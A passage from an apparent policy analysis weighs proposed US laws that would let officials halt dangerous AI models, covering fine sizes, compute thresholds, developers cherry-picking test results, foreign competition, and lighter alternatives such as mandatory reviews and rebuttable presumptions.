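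The proposed fines may be too small. The FRONTIER Act caps fines at $1 million a day for most reporting violations and $10 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. A model with sales of $20 billion a year brings in about $55 million a day, so its developer could pay the larger fine and still profit. The bill's criminal penalties, which include up to ten years in prison for willfully violating an order, would probably matter more.

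### The case against

**A threshold can leave out probability.** The bills specify how large the harm must be but not how likely. Suppose a model is worth $2 billion a year more to society than the next best alternative. Suspending it for 45 days would cost about $250 million. If the suspension would prevent a $1 billion disaster in that period, it is worthwhile when the disaster is more than 25% likely. For a $10 billion disaster, the probability need only exceed 2.5%. A rule that forced officials to act on the size of the harm alone would often lead to the wrong decision. The FRONTIER Act has a better test for its auditors, who must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

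**Thresholds go out of date.** The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that number but not lower it. GPT-5 was probably trained with fewer, and developers keep learning to do more with less compute. The Kill Switch Act covers systems whose computing would cost over $100 million at current cloud prices. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilization, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. If the price falls to $1, they cost $70 million, and the law no longer covers the model, though it is just as dangerous. The bill does require officials to update its definitions every year.

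**Developers can stay under a threshold by choosing which results to report.** A rule might halt any model that completes a simulated cyberattack in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 60% would have an 83% chance of triggering it. If the developer could run the ten-attempt test three times and report only the lowest score, that chance would fall to 58%. Officials can prevent this by running the test themselves or requiring developers to report every attempt.

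**Developers may avoid testing.** A company won't find dangerous capabilities it never looks for. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would require auditors to report on the largest developers at least every six months, and would let the Commerce Department order extra assessments at any time. But its auditors would be immune from almost all lawsuits over harm from the models they assessed, so the main penalty for careless work would be losing their license.

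**Rivals abroad can keep going.** An American order can't stop a Chinese lab, and UK testers found in July that the best open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, about four and a half months. By then, other developers might be offering similar abilities without safeguards. This objection is stronger against a long halt than a short one. The same problem affects companies' own promises, as Anthropic's change of policy in February shows.

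### Responses short of a halt

Most of these objections are strongest when the fixed response is expensive. Officials could instead commit in advance to something cheaper.

A **required review** is the simplest option, and it can be worthwhile even when a test is too weak to justify halting a model. In the first section's example, an alarm from the weak test raises the probability of danger from 5% to 7.3%. Releasing the model then has an expected loss of 7.3, compared with 10 for an automatic six-month delay. If the rule instead requires a 30-day hold while officials run the good test, the expected loss is about 4.6, including 1.7 for the wait, assuming the two tests make independent errors.

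The FRONTIER Act includes some of the steps needed to fix the government's response in advance. If an auditor withdraws an earlier favorable conclusion, it must report to the Commerce Department within seven days, and the developer has 21 days to submit its response along with the auditor's opinion of it. The bill sets no deadline for the department to decide whether that response is good enough. Adding one would require the review to end in a decision by a set date.

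Under a **presumption that the developer can rebut**, unclear evidence counts against the developer. The EU already uses such a presumption for compute, but only to decide which duties apply. Officials could apply one to releases by presuming that a model above a certain hacking score is unsafe for general release until its developer shows that the safeguards work. The FRONTIER Act does the opposite by requiring the Secretary to justify the order at a hearing. The Senate's idea of demanding proof of reasonable precautions is closer to a presumption, although Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable.

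The developer is usually in the best position to provide the evidence, so it makes sense for the developer to bear the burden of proof. But a weak or outdated threshold would force many harmless models through the process. The presumption should expire if officials don't respond to the developer's evidence within a fixed period. Otherwise, an understaffed agency could block a model just by being slow.

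A **required public explanation** leaves officials free to decide but makes it harder to ignore a report. Bank regulators who don't close a critically undercapitalized bank have to document why another course is better. None of the AI bills has an equivalent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to explain an emergency order in writing and tell Congress about it within three days. If an auditor warned of an imminent catastrophe and the Secretary did nothing, the Act would not require the Secretary to tell Congress or the public why. State attorneys general who had signed up for such referrals would know about the warning, but they couldn't suspend the model. Requiring officials to give a written reason within a week or two, with sensitive details removed, would take little effort and would create a record of how they responded to each warning.
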